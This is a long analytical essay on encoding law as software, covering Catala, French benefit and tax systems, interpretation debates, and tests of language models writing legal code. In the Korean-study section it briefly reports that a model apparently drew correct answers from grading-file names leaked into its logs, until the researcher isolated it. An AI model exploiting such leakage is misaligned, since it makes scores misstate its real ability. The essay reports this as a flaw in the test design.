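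Catala also copies a habit of legal drafting that most programming languages handle badly. Statutes tend to give a general rule and put the exceptions somewhere else, sometimes pages later. American tax law, for example, lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income, and a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples. An ordinary program would usually merge the two into one condition. In Catala, each stays next to its own paragraph:

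```
[text of paragraph (1)]
    limit = $250,000

[text of paragraph (2)(A)]
    exception, if the couple meets the conditions:
    limit = $500,000
```

When more than one definition applies, the program follows an order of priority its authors wrote down. A compiler then translates the document into common languages such as C or Python, according to *CUTECat* (2024), a paper on a testing tool for Catala. In principle, an agency's payment system and a website's simulator could both run from the same source.

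Interleaving legal text and code makes interpretations easier to spot but doesn't remove them. The home-sale rule requires the seller to have owned and lived in the house for two of the last five years. In Merigoux's sample, the code beneath that text tests for 730 days. US tax regulations do accept 730 days as two years, but the sample quotes only the statute, so a reader could not tell where the number came from. COHUBICOL's *Catala*, a review of the language, objects on similar grounds to the project's aim of "semantic equivalence" with the law. It argues that a rule's meaning is not all contained in one document, and that the people writing the code usually have no authority to settle that meaning.

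For housing benefit, the team collected 106 pages of legislation and regulations and wrote 7,000 lines of code. The combined document, *Implémentation de texte législatif* (2022), is 285 pages long. The lawyer and the programmer spent 50 hours working as a pair, and legal research and other programming took another 120 hours. In all, the work took the equivalent of one person's time for one and a half to two months.

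At 7,000 lines, the replica is very small for a benefit worth €18 billion a year. It covers only the calculation, while Cristal also has to handle claims, payments and corrections, so Cristal would need more code. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that a readable version of the rules would cost too much.

#### What the replication found

While rebuilding the program and talking to officials, the team identified three types of small choice that developers make when they translate law, and that nobody else notices. The paper names them imprecision, simplification and invisibilisation. The talk gives three examples, all of them choices that had spilled over into the forms claimants fill in, but does not sort them into the three types:

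- A form asks for the date on which a child was conceived, which is medical information, probably because that date made the calculation easier.
- A form simplifies the claimant's family situation in a way that could confuse her. This one is plainly a simplification.
- A borderline case between two of the housing benefits works in the claimant's favour, and may have escaped notice. It seems closest to invisibilisation, since a claimant can't ask for something that nobody shows her.

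The conception date is harder to classify, though it may be the most revealing of the three. An applicant who resented the question would assume that the law required it and would have no reason to suspect that it was there for a programmer's convenience. The published regulations would not help her find out. The team could not confirm its explanation because it could not read the code, which is why the explanation is described as "probable" in the talk.

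The published law also contained errors. One ministerial order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, so a program that followed the text literally would have used almost eight times the correct amount. Another passage referred to a table of figures that was missing. The team reported both errors, and an order of 29 July 2022 corrected them. The officials in charge treated such errors as a normal part of regulatory work. They regarded Cristal as the source of the payments, so a wrong number in the official text presumably alarmed them less than it would alarm a tenant checking her entitlement.

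State public-works engineers at the housing ministry, not lawyers, write the housing-benefit regulations, and they treat them as something close to technical standards. If CNAF tells them it cannot program a rule, they rewrite the rule.

In the heating-grant example, the developers had to work from an existing statute, and Ana could appeal to its words. A French tenant may find that the regulation already matches the software, because officials limited it to what the software could do. Citing the text would then not help her. She would have to challenge the choice officials made in the ministry, perhaps years earlier, and she would need to know that they had made one.

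This evidence is only suggestive. It comes from four interviews with ten officials in the housing, budget and social security directorates, and CNAF's IT department gave few answers. The talk gives no example of a regulation that officials rewrote for this reason, so it is unknown how often this happens or whether it leaves claimants worse off. Some rewritten rules may well be simpler and fairer than the originals.

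The team also built a web simulator from its code. It covers the borderline cases, explains each step of a calculation and links each step to the legislation, which makes it a good example of a decision trace. The team designed it for the officials who draft the regulations, so that they could argue with CNAF on more equal terms. A refused tenant could use the same explanation, though it would show how the replica reached its result, not how Cristal did.

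### Checking a model against another model

An earlier test of Catala, described in a 2021 paper, shows how outsiders can use open code to find errors. The researchers encoded all the rules for French family benefits, which are set out in 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various orders, in about 1,500 lines including the text of the law. They then compared their program with the state's online simulator, which ran on OpenFisca, where the equivalent file has 365 lines of Python. Reading the two side by side, they found that OpenFisca had left out a rule, which was later added.

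The paper's abstract calls the mistake a bug in the "official implementation", but the bug was in the simulator, and the families who used it received their money through Cristal. Cristal could have included the missing rule all along. It could also contain errors that neither public version shares, and comparing OpenFisca with Catala would not reveal them.

*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) finds the same limit across the field. Researchers have checked coded rules against an administration's own code, official calculators, each other's encodings and, in one case, a single official outcome. None of the projects it reviews had compared them with independent records of what happened to real people as the law changed. For benefits, such a comparison would mean collecting actual decisions and recalculating each one under the rules in force on its date. A large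 advice charity probably holds enough decision letters to try it.

So a person in France can inspect a good model of the law and still not see the code that decided her case. The model does give her a much better basis for a challenge than a feeling that the payment looks low. If OpenFisca calculates €240 and the agency awards her €190, she can send the agency the calculation with legal references and ask it to explain the €50 difference. But the agency can reply that OpenFisca has no official standing, and only the agency can look for the line where the two calculations differ.

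French law also gives her some rights to an explanation of automated decisions, and a dispute over a housing-benefit rule can go as far as the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, which ruled on such a dispute in 2026.

CNAF has also run a statistical system since 2010 that, unlike OpenFisca or Cristal, scores benefit recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* found that high scores account for nearly seven in ten of the more than 100,000 people CNAF selects each year for intensive investigation. *CAF*, by the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, says the model learned to predict overpayments, which are concentrated among people whose benefits have the most complicated rules. Fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature, challenged the system before the Conseil d'État in October 2024, and ten more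 had joined them by January 2026. ENAR's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement by one of the new plaintiffs, reports that CNAF published the current model's source code on 15 January after earlier refusals, and that the coalition expected a hearing that spring. The published code could help show which people tend to score highly, but it would not help a tenant check her housing benefit, because the score is used to select people for inspection and not to calculate what they are owed.

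### The income-tax code

The French tax administration has opened up much more of the software that produces its decisions. Taxpayers fill in a return on a state website, and a program works out what they owe. Most of that program consists of rules in M, a small language the administration invented for the purpose, and the administration has published most of those rules. *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts* (Merigoux, Monat and Gaie, 2020) used the published rules to build a mathematical model of the income-tax calculation, which a computer could then search for general properties of the tax. The model was based on the rules that the state itself applied, whereas researchers using OpenFisca study a copy.

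The published rules did not cover the whole tax calculation. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) explains that M, the language the rules are written in, was too limited for some calculations involving returns from several years. The administration handled these with separate "glue code", which runs the M rules several times with different settings. It did not want to publish this code, for security reasons, but let the researchers read it in confidence. A taxpayer whose bill depended on an earlier year could therefore have read every published rule without being able to reproduce the figure.

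The researchers replaced the old machinery with Mlang, an open-source program that translates the M rules into modern programming languages and removes the need for the earlier workarounds. By the time the paper appeared, the administration was officially moving its production system to Mlang. Merigoux also worked on Catala, which would have people write the rules afresh beside the legal text, whereas Mlang keeps the existing M rules and makes them easier to run. COHUBICOL's review describes Catala as a research project focused mainly on French tax law.

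Keeping the M rules also means that the code remains hard to understand. Merigoux shows an extract from the 2020 code in which variables with names like `FLAG_TRTARDIF_R` and `RDSTARDIF_A` fill seventeen lines, and nothing indicates which article of the tax code they apply. One article may correspond to several rules in different places. The administration's own lawyers check the code by writing test cases and do not discuss it with the programmers.

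Those tests, which were private, might be more useful to a taxpayer than the code. Each one describes a household and gives the tax that the administration's lawyers think it should pay, so together they show how the administration interprets the law in hundreds of situations. Mlang passed all 476 usable tests for 2018.

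## Interpretation: does code fix one reading of the law?

To write one of the French tax administration's test cases, a lawyer has to settle what the law means for one household, and the program then has to treat every similar household the same way. Critics of rules as code argue that all encoding works like this, and that it takes interpretation away from the people who ought to be doing it. Put together from several writers, their argument runs:

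1. Legal words have open texture.
2. A program has to return a definite result in every case.
3. Whoever encodes a rule must therefore choose one reading of its words.
4. They choose before any dispute arises, and without a court's authority.
5. Their reading therefore displaces the ones that citizens would argue for and judges would decide between.

### Vehicles in the park

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained open texture with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but the word "vehicle" alone can't settle whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core and the doubtful ones the penumbra. In the penumbra, somebody has to decide whether the rule applies, preferably by considering the ban's purpose. Hart did not want to eliminate the penumbra, because legislators cannot foresee every case. If they fixed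 the meaning of every word in advance, they would be deciding cases they had never imagined.

In 1958 the American scholar Lon Fuller answered Hart with a counterexample involving the ban on vehicles in the park. Suppose some local patriots want to put a working army truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is doubtful that the ban should apply. The application of a rule can therefore be in doubt even when a case falls within the core meaning of its words. A developer encoding the rule can flag a word that looks vague, but has no reason to flag a clear one until a case like this arises.

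"Living alone" has a core and a penumbra too. It clearly covers a tenant who shares her flat with nobody and excludes one who lives with her husband, but Ana's case is less clear because her brother sleeps at her flat three nights a week. One official might count the nights and decide that she mostly lives alone. Another might ask where her brother is registered, or whether he helps with the bills. If parliament meant the grant for people who heat a home on a single income, whether he helps with the bills seems most relevant, but the enacted sentence doesn't mention it. These readings are all reasonable, and they can give different answers.

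Oddly, the developers of the heating-grant program never chose between them. Their program only records whether Ana ticked a box. The reading they did fix was of "monthly income", which looks as if it needs no interpreting. Legal words do have open texture, then, but it is a poor guide to where encoding does harm, since a careful developer will probably leave an obviously vague word to a person. (The tick box has a fault of its own. It hands Ana a legal question without telling her that it is one.)

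### Diver's case against computational legalism

Mireille Hildebrandt, the legal scholar who led the COHUBICOL project, sees the openness of text to interpretation as a protection. Unlike running code, a written rule has to be interpreted before officials can apply it, which gives the person affected a chance to propose a different interpretation.

Diver develops this view in the project's study of code-driven law by distinguishing legality from legalism. Legality gives citizens some part, however distant, in making rules and interpreting them in particular cases, while legalism treats rules as commands that citizens must obey. His term "computational legalism" describes where law is heading when governments write it directly as executable code. He also objects to encoding the substance of a rule in advance, which he says is to "do the job of the law before it gets the chance".

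He doesn't condemn rules as code wholesale. The study places its varieties in three stages, in order of their likely impact on law.

| Stage | What people produce | Effect on interpretation, according to Diver |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Structure | Tags for a law's sections, cross-references and dates in force | Very little, as long as the tags do not claim to state what the law means |
| 2. Logic | A formal version of a rule's if-then structure, used to check a draft or develop policy | Small while the end product is still a text, larger once an agency uses the logic to give advice or deliver a service |
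| 3. Execution | Rules in special programming languages, and possibly laws written as code first | Large, because the code acts before anyone has interpreted the rule for the case |

Diver sees benefits in the first two stages, despite his criticism of legalism. Tagged statutes are easier to search, which helps people build legal arguments. Logic checking can catch a condition that nobody could meet, or a reference to a section that does not exist. Without it, somebody might have to go to court over a drafting mistake, taking up time that judges could spend on disputes about what the law ought to mean.

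He places Catala and RegelSpraak at the third stage. RegelSpraak is a restricted form of Dutch in which the Netherlands' tax authority writes its rules. Every RegelSpraak rule has the form "result if condition", and the authority wants rules that are "only interpretable in one way". An engineer would call that a quality standard, but it is also a clear admission that encoding selects a reading.

Diver's argument is strongest against a parliament enacting laws as code and generating the text from that code afterwards. People with access to the code would know what the state was going to do, while everyone else would be interpreting a document that had no effect on the result. No government discussed so far does this, and Diver notes that most supporters of rules as code do not want it.

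Diver's argument is weaker when applied to a benefits office. He concedes that legal texts are often obscure and expensive to use. For most claimants, text-driven law has meant a clerk, a manual and a letter of refusal, which is already fairly close to legalism. The stages are also arranged by technology, which can mislead. An agency could have programmed Ana's refusal in COBOL thirty years ago without having heard of rules as code, and the program would still have acted before anyone considered her case.

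### Code that stops and asks

It isn't true that a program has to return a definite result. The British Nationality Act program could answer that Peter was a citizen "if he is of good character". Matthew Waddington, who leads Jersey's computer-readable legislation project, has made a general principle out of this approach. He explained it to Soni and Adithya, in *On Rules as Code, Legislative Drafting, and Discretion*, a podcast interview, using an invented law under which anyone with a dog in their house must display a notice that is readable from the street. His version of the code would contain only the logic:

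```
if   this animal is a dog            (a person answers)
and  it is kept at this house        (a person answers)
then the householder must display a notice
     that is readable from the street (a person answers)
```

Each question can be hard to answer. If a divorced couple have the dog in alternate weeks, somebody has to decide whether it is "kept" at either house. But anyone who answers yes to the first two questions has to accept that the householder needs a notice.

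A government could avoid relying on human answers by making the dog-licence register conclusive and having software read the notices in street photographs. It would then prosecute householders because the register was out of date or because a passer-by had walked in front of the camera. Waddington calls the idea ludicrous and doubts that anything in legislation can be completely automated.

He sees nothing wrong with vague words such as "reasonable", which drafters use all the time, so long as the statute makes clear whose opinion counts. But he objects when a coder replaces the words of the law with an approximation and relies on a judge to correct it later. The heating-grant developers did this when they substituted wages received in a month for "monthly income". One of the best-known advocates of rules as code and one of its more searching critics would probably agree on Ana's case.

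Waddington's method deals well with "living alone", since the office could replace the tick box with a few questions and have an officer judge the answers. It would not have helped Ana with the income line, because a program can prompt for an answer only where the people who wrote it saw a question, and nobody saw one there.

Diver also argues that relying on coders to keep a "human-in-the-loop" lets them choose both how to read the rule and where anyone may depart from that reading. In New Zealand's rates-rebate sample, for example, the coders left the number of dependants for a person to enter, but decided for themselves what zero dependants should mean.

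If drafters encoded a bill's logic as they wrote it, as Waddington's project proposes, parliament would see which questions were being left for a person to decide. That is a good answer for new laws, though he admits that older statutes are much harder. Their logic may itself be open to argument, as it was in the section where Layman Allen found eight readings.

A benefits office also cannot leave a question open for ever, since it has to pay Ana 60 or nothing. Even so, the developers need not be the ones who settle it. If they had noticed the ambiguity, the program could have shown both results:

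```
wages counted when earned:     1400    grant 60
wages counted when received:   2800    no grant
the readings differ: an officer must decide
```

Every such referral takes staff time, which the agency probably bought the software to save. But the two readings differ only for people near the limit whose pay dates have slipped, so referring these cases would take little time. If thousands of cases raised the same doubt, an agency would be under pressure to pick one reading and automate it.

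### Which income counts

Other defenders of encoding say that developers have less discretion than critics suppose. Lisa Burton Crawford, an Australian legal scholar, and Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf all point out that much legislation already consists of prescriptive "if, then" rules. If parliament has written something close to an algorithm, copying it into a computer would seem to add little interpretation.

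French housing benefit is a fair test of this, because the law on it is mostly arithmetic. Bloomberg Tax's *France Administrative Supreme Court Clarifies Treatment of Daily Workplace Accident Allowance* (2026) describes a dispute over what goes into the calculation. A family benefits office had refused the benefit to someone receiving daily payments after a workplace accident. The administrative court in Versailles annulled the refusal, and the case went to the Conseil d'État, which held on 30 April 2026 (decision 501601) that the payments count as income for this benefit and that a 10 per cent deduction for professional expenses applies.

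Suppose a claimant received €10,000 of these payments in a year. Before the ruling, a developer looking for the correct figure could have found some support for several:

| Approach | Income counted |
|---|---|
| Leave accident payments out | €0 |
| Follow income tax, which covers half of them | €5,000 |
| Count them, less 10 per cent | €9,000 |
| Count them in full | €10,000 |

The ruling supports a figure of €9,000 if the deduction covers the whole payment. A program would have applied any of the four readings without arithmetic errors.

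The mismatch with tax law was already known during the parliament of 1997 to 2002, when the deputy Didier Quentin complained in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 67083* that the tax authorities and the housing-benefit rules treated accident payments differently. The half shown in the table dates from the budget law for 2010, which made 50 per cent of the payments taxable, according to a ministerial answer in the Assemblée nationale. "Income" has no single meaning even within the French state, so a developer who reuses the tax department's figure has interpreted the housing rules, whether or not she realises it.

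A second ruling of the same day concerned a vaguer phrase. Unemployed claimants get a deduction from the earnings that the office counts, and they lose it when they return to a "paid professional activity". In its bulletin of rulings for late April, the Conseil d'État (2026) explains that the activity must bring in regular income, and that low and occasional earnings do not end the deduction. A program that ended the deduction for any wage above zero would therefore be wrong.

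But the bulletin gives no figure for "low" and no number of months for "regular". The court interpreted one open phrase by using others, as courts often do. A developer updating the software must now either invent a threshold or send the doubtful cases to an officer. A future claimant could challenge an invented threshold in court. The bulletin also cites a similar 2018 ruling on another housing benefit, so even a question that a court has answered can arise again under a related scheme.

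Sometimes it is hard to tell a disputed reading from bad data. *Calcul de l'allocation logement et indemnités journalières*, a 2022 written question by the deputy Jean-Luc Warsmann in the Assemblée nationale, describes people who lost entitlements because the benefits office counted daily allowances as their income when the money had gone to their employers. This may have been an error in a data feed. Or someone may have taken "allowance paid for this person" to mean "allowance this person received", which would be an interpretation hidden in the definition of a data field.

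Lawmakers can remove some of these doubts by writing a more precise rule. France used to base housing benefit on earnings from two years earlier. According to an Assemblée nationale report, the office now uses earnings from a twelve-month period that ends shortly before the payment, and recalculates the benefit every quarter. Unlike the heating-grant statute, this rule specifies which months count.

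A longer period would help Ana, but not always. Twelve wages of 1,400 come to 16,800, which is below a yearly limit of 18,000. But a period that started on 1 March would include the late February wage as well as the next twelve. Those thirteen wages come to 18,200, so the office would refuse her again unless the rule also specified that wages count when she earns them.

The two rulings show that a prescriptive rule leaves developers with more to decide than its form suggests. Millions of French households receive housing benefit, and two rulings cannot show how many of their payments depend on a contestable reading, so they give no reason to doubt most benefit calculations.

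### Manuals and circulars

Developers, like the officials who wrote the manuals before them, have no authority to settle what a statute means. CNAF's manual for 2005–2006 listed which income staff should leave out of the calculation and in what circumstances. It even specified that two months of unemployment run from date to date. Somebody has to make such choices, generally before any court has ruled, if two offices are to treat the same claimant alike.

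Consistency has some value for claimants too. Waddington points out that if officials assessed every family individually, different officials would reach different results, which is unfair in its own way. A clerk who knew Ana might have noticed that her account showed two months' pay and approved the grant, while another clerk might have refused it. The program treats everyone in Ana's position the same, so an error in its reading of the law affects all of them, with no clerk to notice that the result looks odd.

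A manual or circular can also be easier to challenge than a program. In December 2024 a CNAF circular set out how family benefits offices should treat a supplement paid to parents of disabled children. Parents who lost their jobs then lost the supplement too, because they were drawing unemployment benefit. Aubry reports in *Compléments d'AEEH* that TouPI, an association supporting people with cognitive disabilities and their families, asked for the circular's repeal in early 2025, and that the Conseil d'État later ordered CNAF to repeal it.

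TouPI could challenge CNAF's reading directly because CNAF had put it in a dated document. The association did not have to win one family's claim and hope that the fund would apply the result to the others. If the instruction had existed only as a condition in the fund's closed software, parents would have seen individual refusals, and TouPI would have had to work out their common cause before it could ask anyone to remove it.

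### From one reading to the only reading

The argument's last step does not follow from the earlier ones. An office can work with a single reading for years without displacing anyone else's, provided that people can find out what it is and a court can reject it. Florian Roussel (2026), the *rapporteur public* who gave the court an independent legal opinion before it decided a housing aid case, notes in *N° 500626* that French administrative courts have heard disputes over the conditions for the main housing benefit since 1977 and for the others since 2020. Software has calculated the payments for most of that time, but the Conseil d'État still decided for itself in April 2026 what counts as income.

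But judges see only the cases that people bring. Diver fears a two-tier system in which people who can pay for legal advice argue about what the law means, and everyone else has to accept the program's output. For the second group, the program's reading has the same effect as the law, even if no court has endorsed it. He also worries that the software may not be updated after a ruling. Lawyers say that a statute is "always speaking", because courts can adapt its meaning to new circumstances, but Diver complains that inaccurate code may be "never listening". If nobody is responsible for putting a judgment into the software, the claimant who won is paid, but the program keeps applying the reading that the court rejected.

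The argument therefore depends on its claim about displacement, which concerns institutions more than code. An office's reading can displace the others when claimants cannot learn that it exists, or when a reviewer treats the program's result as if it were the statute. Displacement can also happen earlier, as when French housing officials rewrote rules to suit CNAF's software. Agencies could do most of this with paper, but software makes it easier because a reading in a closed program is harder to find and nobody has to reconsider it each time the program applies it.

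## When the text and the code disagree

An office that wants to check its program against the law has no list of right answers to use. Only a court can settle what a statute means, and it does so one dispute at a time. Australia's federal courts cannot give advice in advance, because the constitution limits them to cases in which somebody's right or duty is at stake. The office therefore has to compare its code with something else, such as a second encoding, a written specification, an existing calculator or a record of past cases. If the comparison exposes a mistake, somebody has to decide whether the text or the code applies to the people affected.

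### Three coders and the Copyright Act

If encoding were just translation, competent people who encoded the same section should produce similar code. Witt, Huggins and colleagues tested this on the Australian Copyright Act 1968 in *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (2021). In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants who had encoded legislation together before spent up to seven and a half hours a week for two weeks encoding parts of the Act in Turnip, a language for rules about what people must, may and must not do.

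A Turnip coder first defines "atoms", which are simple statements that can be true or false, such as "the use is for research", and then links them into if-then rules. In the first week the three coders worked on sections 40, 41, 41A and 42 without talking to each other. These sections let people use copyright material for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. At the start of the second week the coders met for two hours and agreed on a shared list of atoms. They then separately encoded sections 31, 32 and 36, which cover what copyright is, which works have it and what infringes it.

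The team scored similarity by dividing the number of atoms or rules that two coders had in common by the average number they had written. In the first week the coders shared 4 per cent of their atoms and none of their rules. After the meeting they shared 58 per cent of their atoms and 1 per cent of their rules.

These scores exaggerate the disagreement because the software compared strings of text. If one coder wrote "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another split it into two, the software would find nothing in common, even though both versions always give the same result. The team therefore edited the files by hand to standardise names and tenses and repair rules that would not run, then scored them again.

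A later study, *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), had eight law students in Dhaka, in two groups of four, code nearly the same sections. The researchers trained them in a stricter method, in which the coder identifies the subject, verb and object of each provision before writing any code. They monitored the students on the first batch of sections but not on the second.

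| Who encoded, and how | Atoms shared, before and after matching by hand | Rules shared, before and after matching by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Australian coders, working alone | 4% → 40% | 0% → 17% |
| Australian coders, after agreeing on atoms | 58% → 85% | 1% → 39% |
| Dhaka students, working alone | 47% → 58% | 18% → 38% |
| Dhaka students, monitored | 89% → 98% | 87% → 97% |

Both experiments were very small, and the sections changed between stages, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The students agreed almost perfectly only while the researchers were watching. When they worked alone, they shared about as many rules as the Australians had after their meeting. Agreement is useful on a large project, which needs several coders whose work fits together, because even a proficient coder reportedly gets through only four or five pages of law a day. It is weaker evidence that the code is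 right, since coders with the same training may make the same mistakes.

Some of the differences that remained after the cleaning would matter to someone relying on the Act. One Australian coder put "research or study" into a single atom, and another kept them separate. An Australian court had already considered separately whether an activity was research and whether it was study, so the combined atom could hide a distinction that decides a case. The coders weren't at fault for this, because they had been told to encode the statute and leave out the case law. Section 40 also lists five matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard in judging whether a use is fair. One of the three coders entered them as ordinary facts, which loses the duty to consider them. Where a term was plainly vague, such as "sufficient acknowledgment", the coders marked it with an asterisk to show that a person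 would have to interpret it.

Witt and colleagues conclude that checking an encoding involves two tasks. Technical validation means checking that the code follows the rules of its language and fits with the other files. In legal alignment, the coder follows the steps an Australian court would, from the words to the rest of the Act, its purpose and the case law, and finishes with tests drawn from decided cases. The two tasks can conflict, because rearranging a rule so that it runs may change what it means. Even a coder who completes every step can claim only that the code is aligned with the law as courts have read it so far. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider shift among researchers towards this approach and away from the assumption that coders could translate law literally.

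### Encoding by language models

Researchers are now using language models to turn legislation into code. They report the results as percentages, but their tests differ a good deal.

Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, had a model turn data-breach laws from 13 American states into Python code, which passed 89.4 per cent of their tests. Each test compared the code's label for one feature of a provision, such as whether it was an obligation or which rule it made an exception to, with a label the researchers had written themselves. Under Maryland's law, a company may delay telling people about a breach if a law enforcement agency determines that the notice would impede an investigation. The code records this as a permission and stores the condition as a quotation from the statute. Although the Python runs, it is mostly machine-readable law. A program could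 use it to find every exception in the 13 laws, but not to work out whether a particular company may wait.

*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) reports a harder test. A Dutch government website lets people check whether they need a permit for something like a wind turbine, and the government publishes the 95 decision models behind the answers together with the legal articles they apply. Graus asked GPT-5.1 to rebuild each model from the articles, five times under each of four conditions. In the two conditions where he could compare outcomes, GPT-5.1 also received the list of questions and possible answers. When he ran 58 of the rebuilt models on 13,080 combinations of inputs, they gave the same answer as the government's models 51 to 53 per cent of the time on average.

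OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 with stronger models, so the score is a poor guide to what a model could do today. The test was also severe, because combinations that would almost never occur counted as much as common ones. Among the best of the five attempts for each model, a third matched the official version completely and half matched it at least 90 per cent of the time. An agency encoding a new law could not pick out the best attempt this way, because it would have no official version to compare against.

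Structural similarity to the official model did not reliably show whether a rebuilt model would give the same answers. One rebuilt wind-turbine model had a similarity of 0.85 out of 1 but gave the same answer as the official model in only 30 per cent of cases. A model for alarm systems used two decision steps where the government had used nine, yet its answers matched every time. A reviewer who judges generated code by how its diagram looks could therefore approve a bad model or reject a good one.

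*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* describes two other recent projects on American tax. Law&Order repairs generated tax programs using an open-source tax solver, then tests them on returns that other people prepared. Synedrion checks its software against a reference that its developers wrote by hand. Each project covers a single tax year, so neither shows whether a model can identify which year's rules apply.

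In all these studies, the score depends on who wrote the reference answers, so a rebuilt Dutch model that corrected an official misreading of the law would have lost points.

### What a proof leaves out

Language models can also apply a rule directly, without writing code first. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested eight models on rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented law on certifying spacecraft. It missed the other seven, and when the team asked each of those ten more times, none of the 70 answers was correct. By April it was answering most of the seven correctly, although the model's name and version had not changed. An agency that had tested the model in March would not have known that it behaved differently a month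 later.

Their company, Aethis, sells an alternative. A language model drafts the rules as code, experts check them, and a logic solver applies them to each case. The solver matched the written rules in all 225 of the team's scenarios, as it was bound to, because a solver applies those rules exactly. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge this. They claim to have moved the uncertainty from individual decisions to the specification, the precise statement of what the program should do, where people can examine it.

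The same limit applies to machine-checked proofs of software, which can establish that a program follows its specification in every possible case:

```
a proof can show:   for every case x,  program(x) = specification(x)
it cannot show:     for every case x,  specification(x) = law(x)
```

The specification for the program used to refuse Ana was the agency manual, which counted wages in the month they reached her account. The program followed the manual perfectly, and a mathematician could have proved it. With that proof, the office could have truthfully told a reviewer that its software was provably correct, which would have left Ana worse off than before.

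Computers can still help people find a bad specification. *10 Questions and Answers about Rules as Code*, a practitioner's reply to the team behind New Zealand's *Legislation as Code* study, points out that ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 possible cases. No lawyer would work through them all, but a computer easily can, and a person can then search the results for anything odd. That search would have found the $100,000 subsidy in New Zealand's rates-rebate sample.

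Errors are harder to spot when no single result looks odd. A refusal at an income of 2,800, for example, seems sensible. Testers can then use metamorphic testing, in which they change one fact that ought not to matter and see whether the answer changes. If Ana's employer had paid her on 28 February instead of 1 March, the program would have given her the grant. But a tester would have to think of varying the pay date and believe that it ought not to matter, and that belief makes up much of Ana's legal argument.

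Another way to find problems is to compare separate encodings of the same law. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* reviews work by Vernie and Grabmair in which language models separately encode the same European Union provisions. A solver then finds inputs for which the versions give different results, and experts review those cases. If one coder had counted wages when earned and another when received, a solver would have produced a tenant with Ana's two pay dates within moments, and the office could have asked for legal advice before it refused anyone. If both had counted wages when received, the solver would have found no difference between their versions.

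### Grading code against what happened

The other way to check an encoding is to compare it with records of what happened to people or firms under the law. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, a November 2026 paper by the engineering researcher Jinhyung Bae, does this for South Korea. Small and medium-sized firms there get advantages in tax, public procurement and finance, and listed companies state in their annual reports whether they qualify as small or medium-sized. Bae collected 10,901 of these statements, covering 1,677 companies from 2015 to 2023, and compared them with the results of code that applied the law as Bae read it.

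The basic test is whether a firm's average revenue is below a ceiling for its industry, and a firm that outgrows the ceiling usually keeps its status for three more years. When the government replaced the test in 2015, it let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. That provision is in an addendum to the decree, where a coder working from the main text would miss it. Code without it agreed with the companies 83 to 86 per cent of the time for 2015 to 2017, and adding it raised agreement to 89 or 90 per cent.

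The wording could mean that a firm still too large when its protection ended in 2018 lost its status at once, or that it got the ordinary three years of grace. Bae found no court or ministry that had chosen between these readings. In the records, they gave different results for 189 of the statements. Immediate loss, which was Bae's own reading, fitted 130 of these, and the grace period fitted 59.

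Companies don't decide what the law means, and some of the 59 seem to have repeated a sentence from the year before. But a firm that says it has lost its status is giving up benefits, so it has probably thought about the rule. The result is also fragile, because the split was close until Bae corrected errors in the software that extracted the statements from the reports. It is modest evidence for one reading, but more than a coder could get by rereading the decree.

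Four language models then wrote code for the same law: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B. Bae varied which provisions they received and graded every program twice, once against Bae's own code and once against the companies' statements. For Gemini, the main model in the study, the average scores included these:

| Law supplied to the model | Agreement with Bae's code | Agreement with the companies |
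|---|---|---|
| Exactly the provisions needed | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| A fixed list of the main provisions | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| None | 93.9% | 86.6% |

The high score in the middle column shows how closely the model matched Bae's reading of the law, which is not always correct. Supplying the right provisions raised the score by 5 points on that measure and by less than half as much when measured against the companies. Some of that drop is to be expected, since a program that copies Bae's code faithfully also copies its mistakes. In the comparison that Bae had planned in advance, no way of selecting the provisions was better across all four models.

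Bae also had to discard a first round of tests because the names of the grading files had appeared in 33 of 78 logs. In that round, Gemini named the correct revenue ceiling every time when it was given no law. Once Bae isolated Gemini from the files, it did so 60 per cent of the time.

The remaining gap of 11 per cent probably overstates how often Bae's code misread the law. In a sample of 60 disagreements, about a third pointed to rules on ownership by larger groups, which the code left out, and about a quarter to grace periods that firms had used before the data began. Some companies will also have misjudged their own status.

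This test is stronger than the usual one, which checks whether new code agrees with the agency's own calculator. A developer whose code reproduced Ana's refusal would score 100 per cent against the office's program, while one whose code followed a reading that a tribunal might adopt would fail. Agreement shows that the two programs are based on the same reading of the statute. That is useful to an agency replacing an old system, and disagreement can expose a plain omission, as it did when French researchers compared two public models of family benefits.

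A benefits office's real decisions would be only slightly better as a benchmark, because the office's program produced them. The Korean records are valuable because the companies wrote them without seeing Bae's code. For a benefit, the nearest equivalent is probably the decisions that tribunals have overturned. The sample would be skewed, since most people never appeal, but it would contain the cases in which a tribunal had compared the office's reading with the statute and rejected it.

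### Which version prevails

If one of these checks shows that the code and the text differ, what happens next depends on the code's legal status. Jeffrey Barnes, commenting on the OECD's 2020 paper, thought any credible project had to settle that status with the principles of statutory interpretation in mind. A parliament could enact the code, making it the law. A government could publish it as an official interpretation, which agencies follow but courts can reject. Or an agency could offer it as guidance with no legal force.

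In *Legislation as Code*, Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes advised against enacting code as law. According to the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021), they argued that it would undermine the separation of powers and the role of the judiciary, and would give too much power to the executive.

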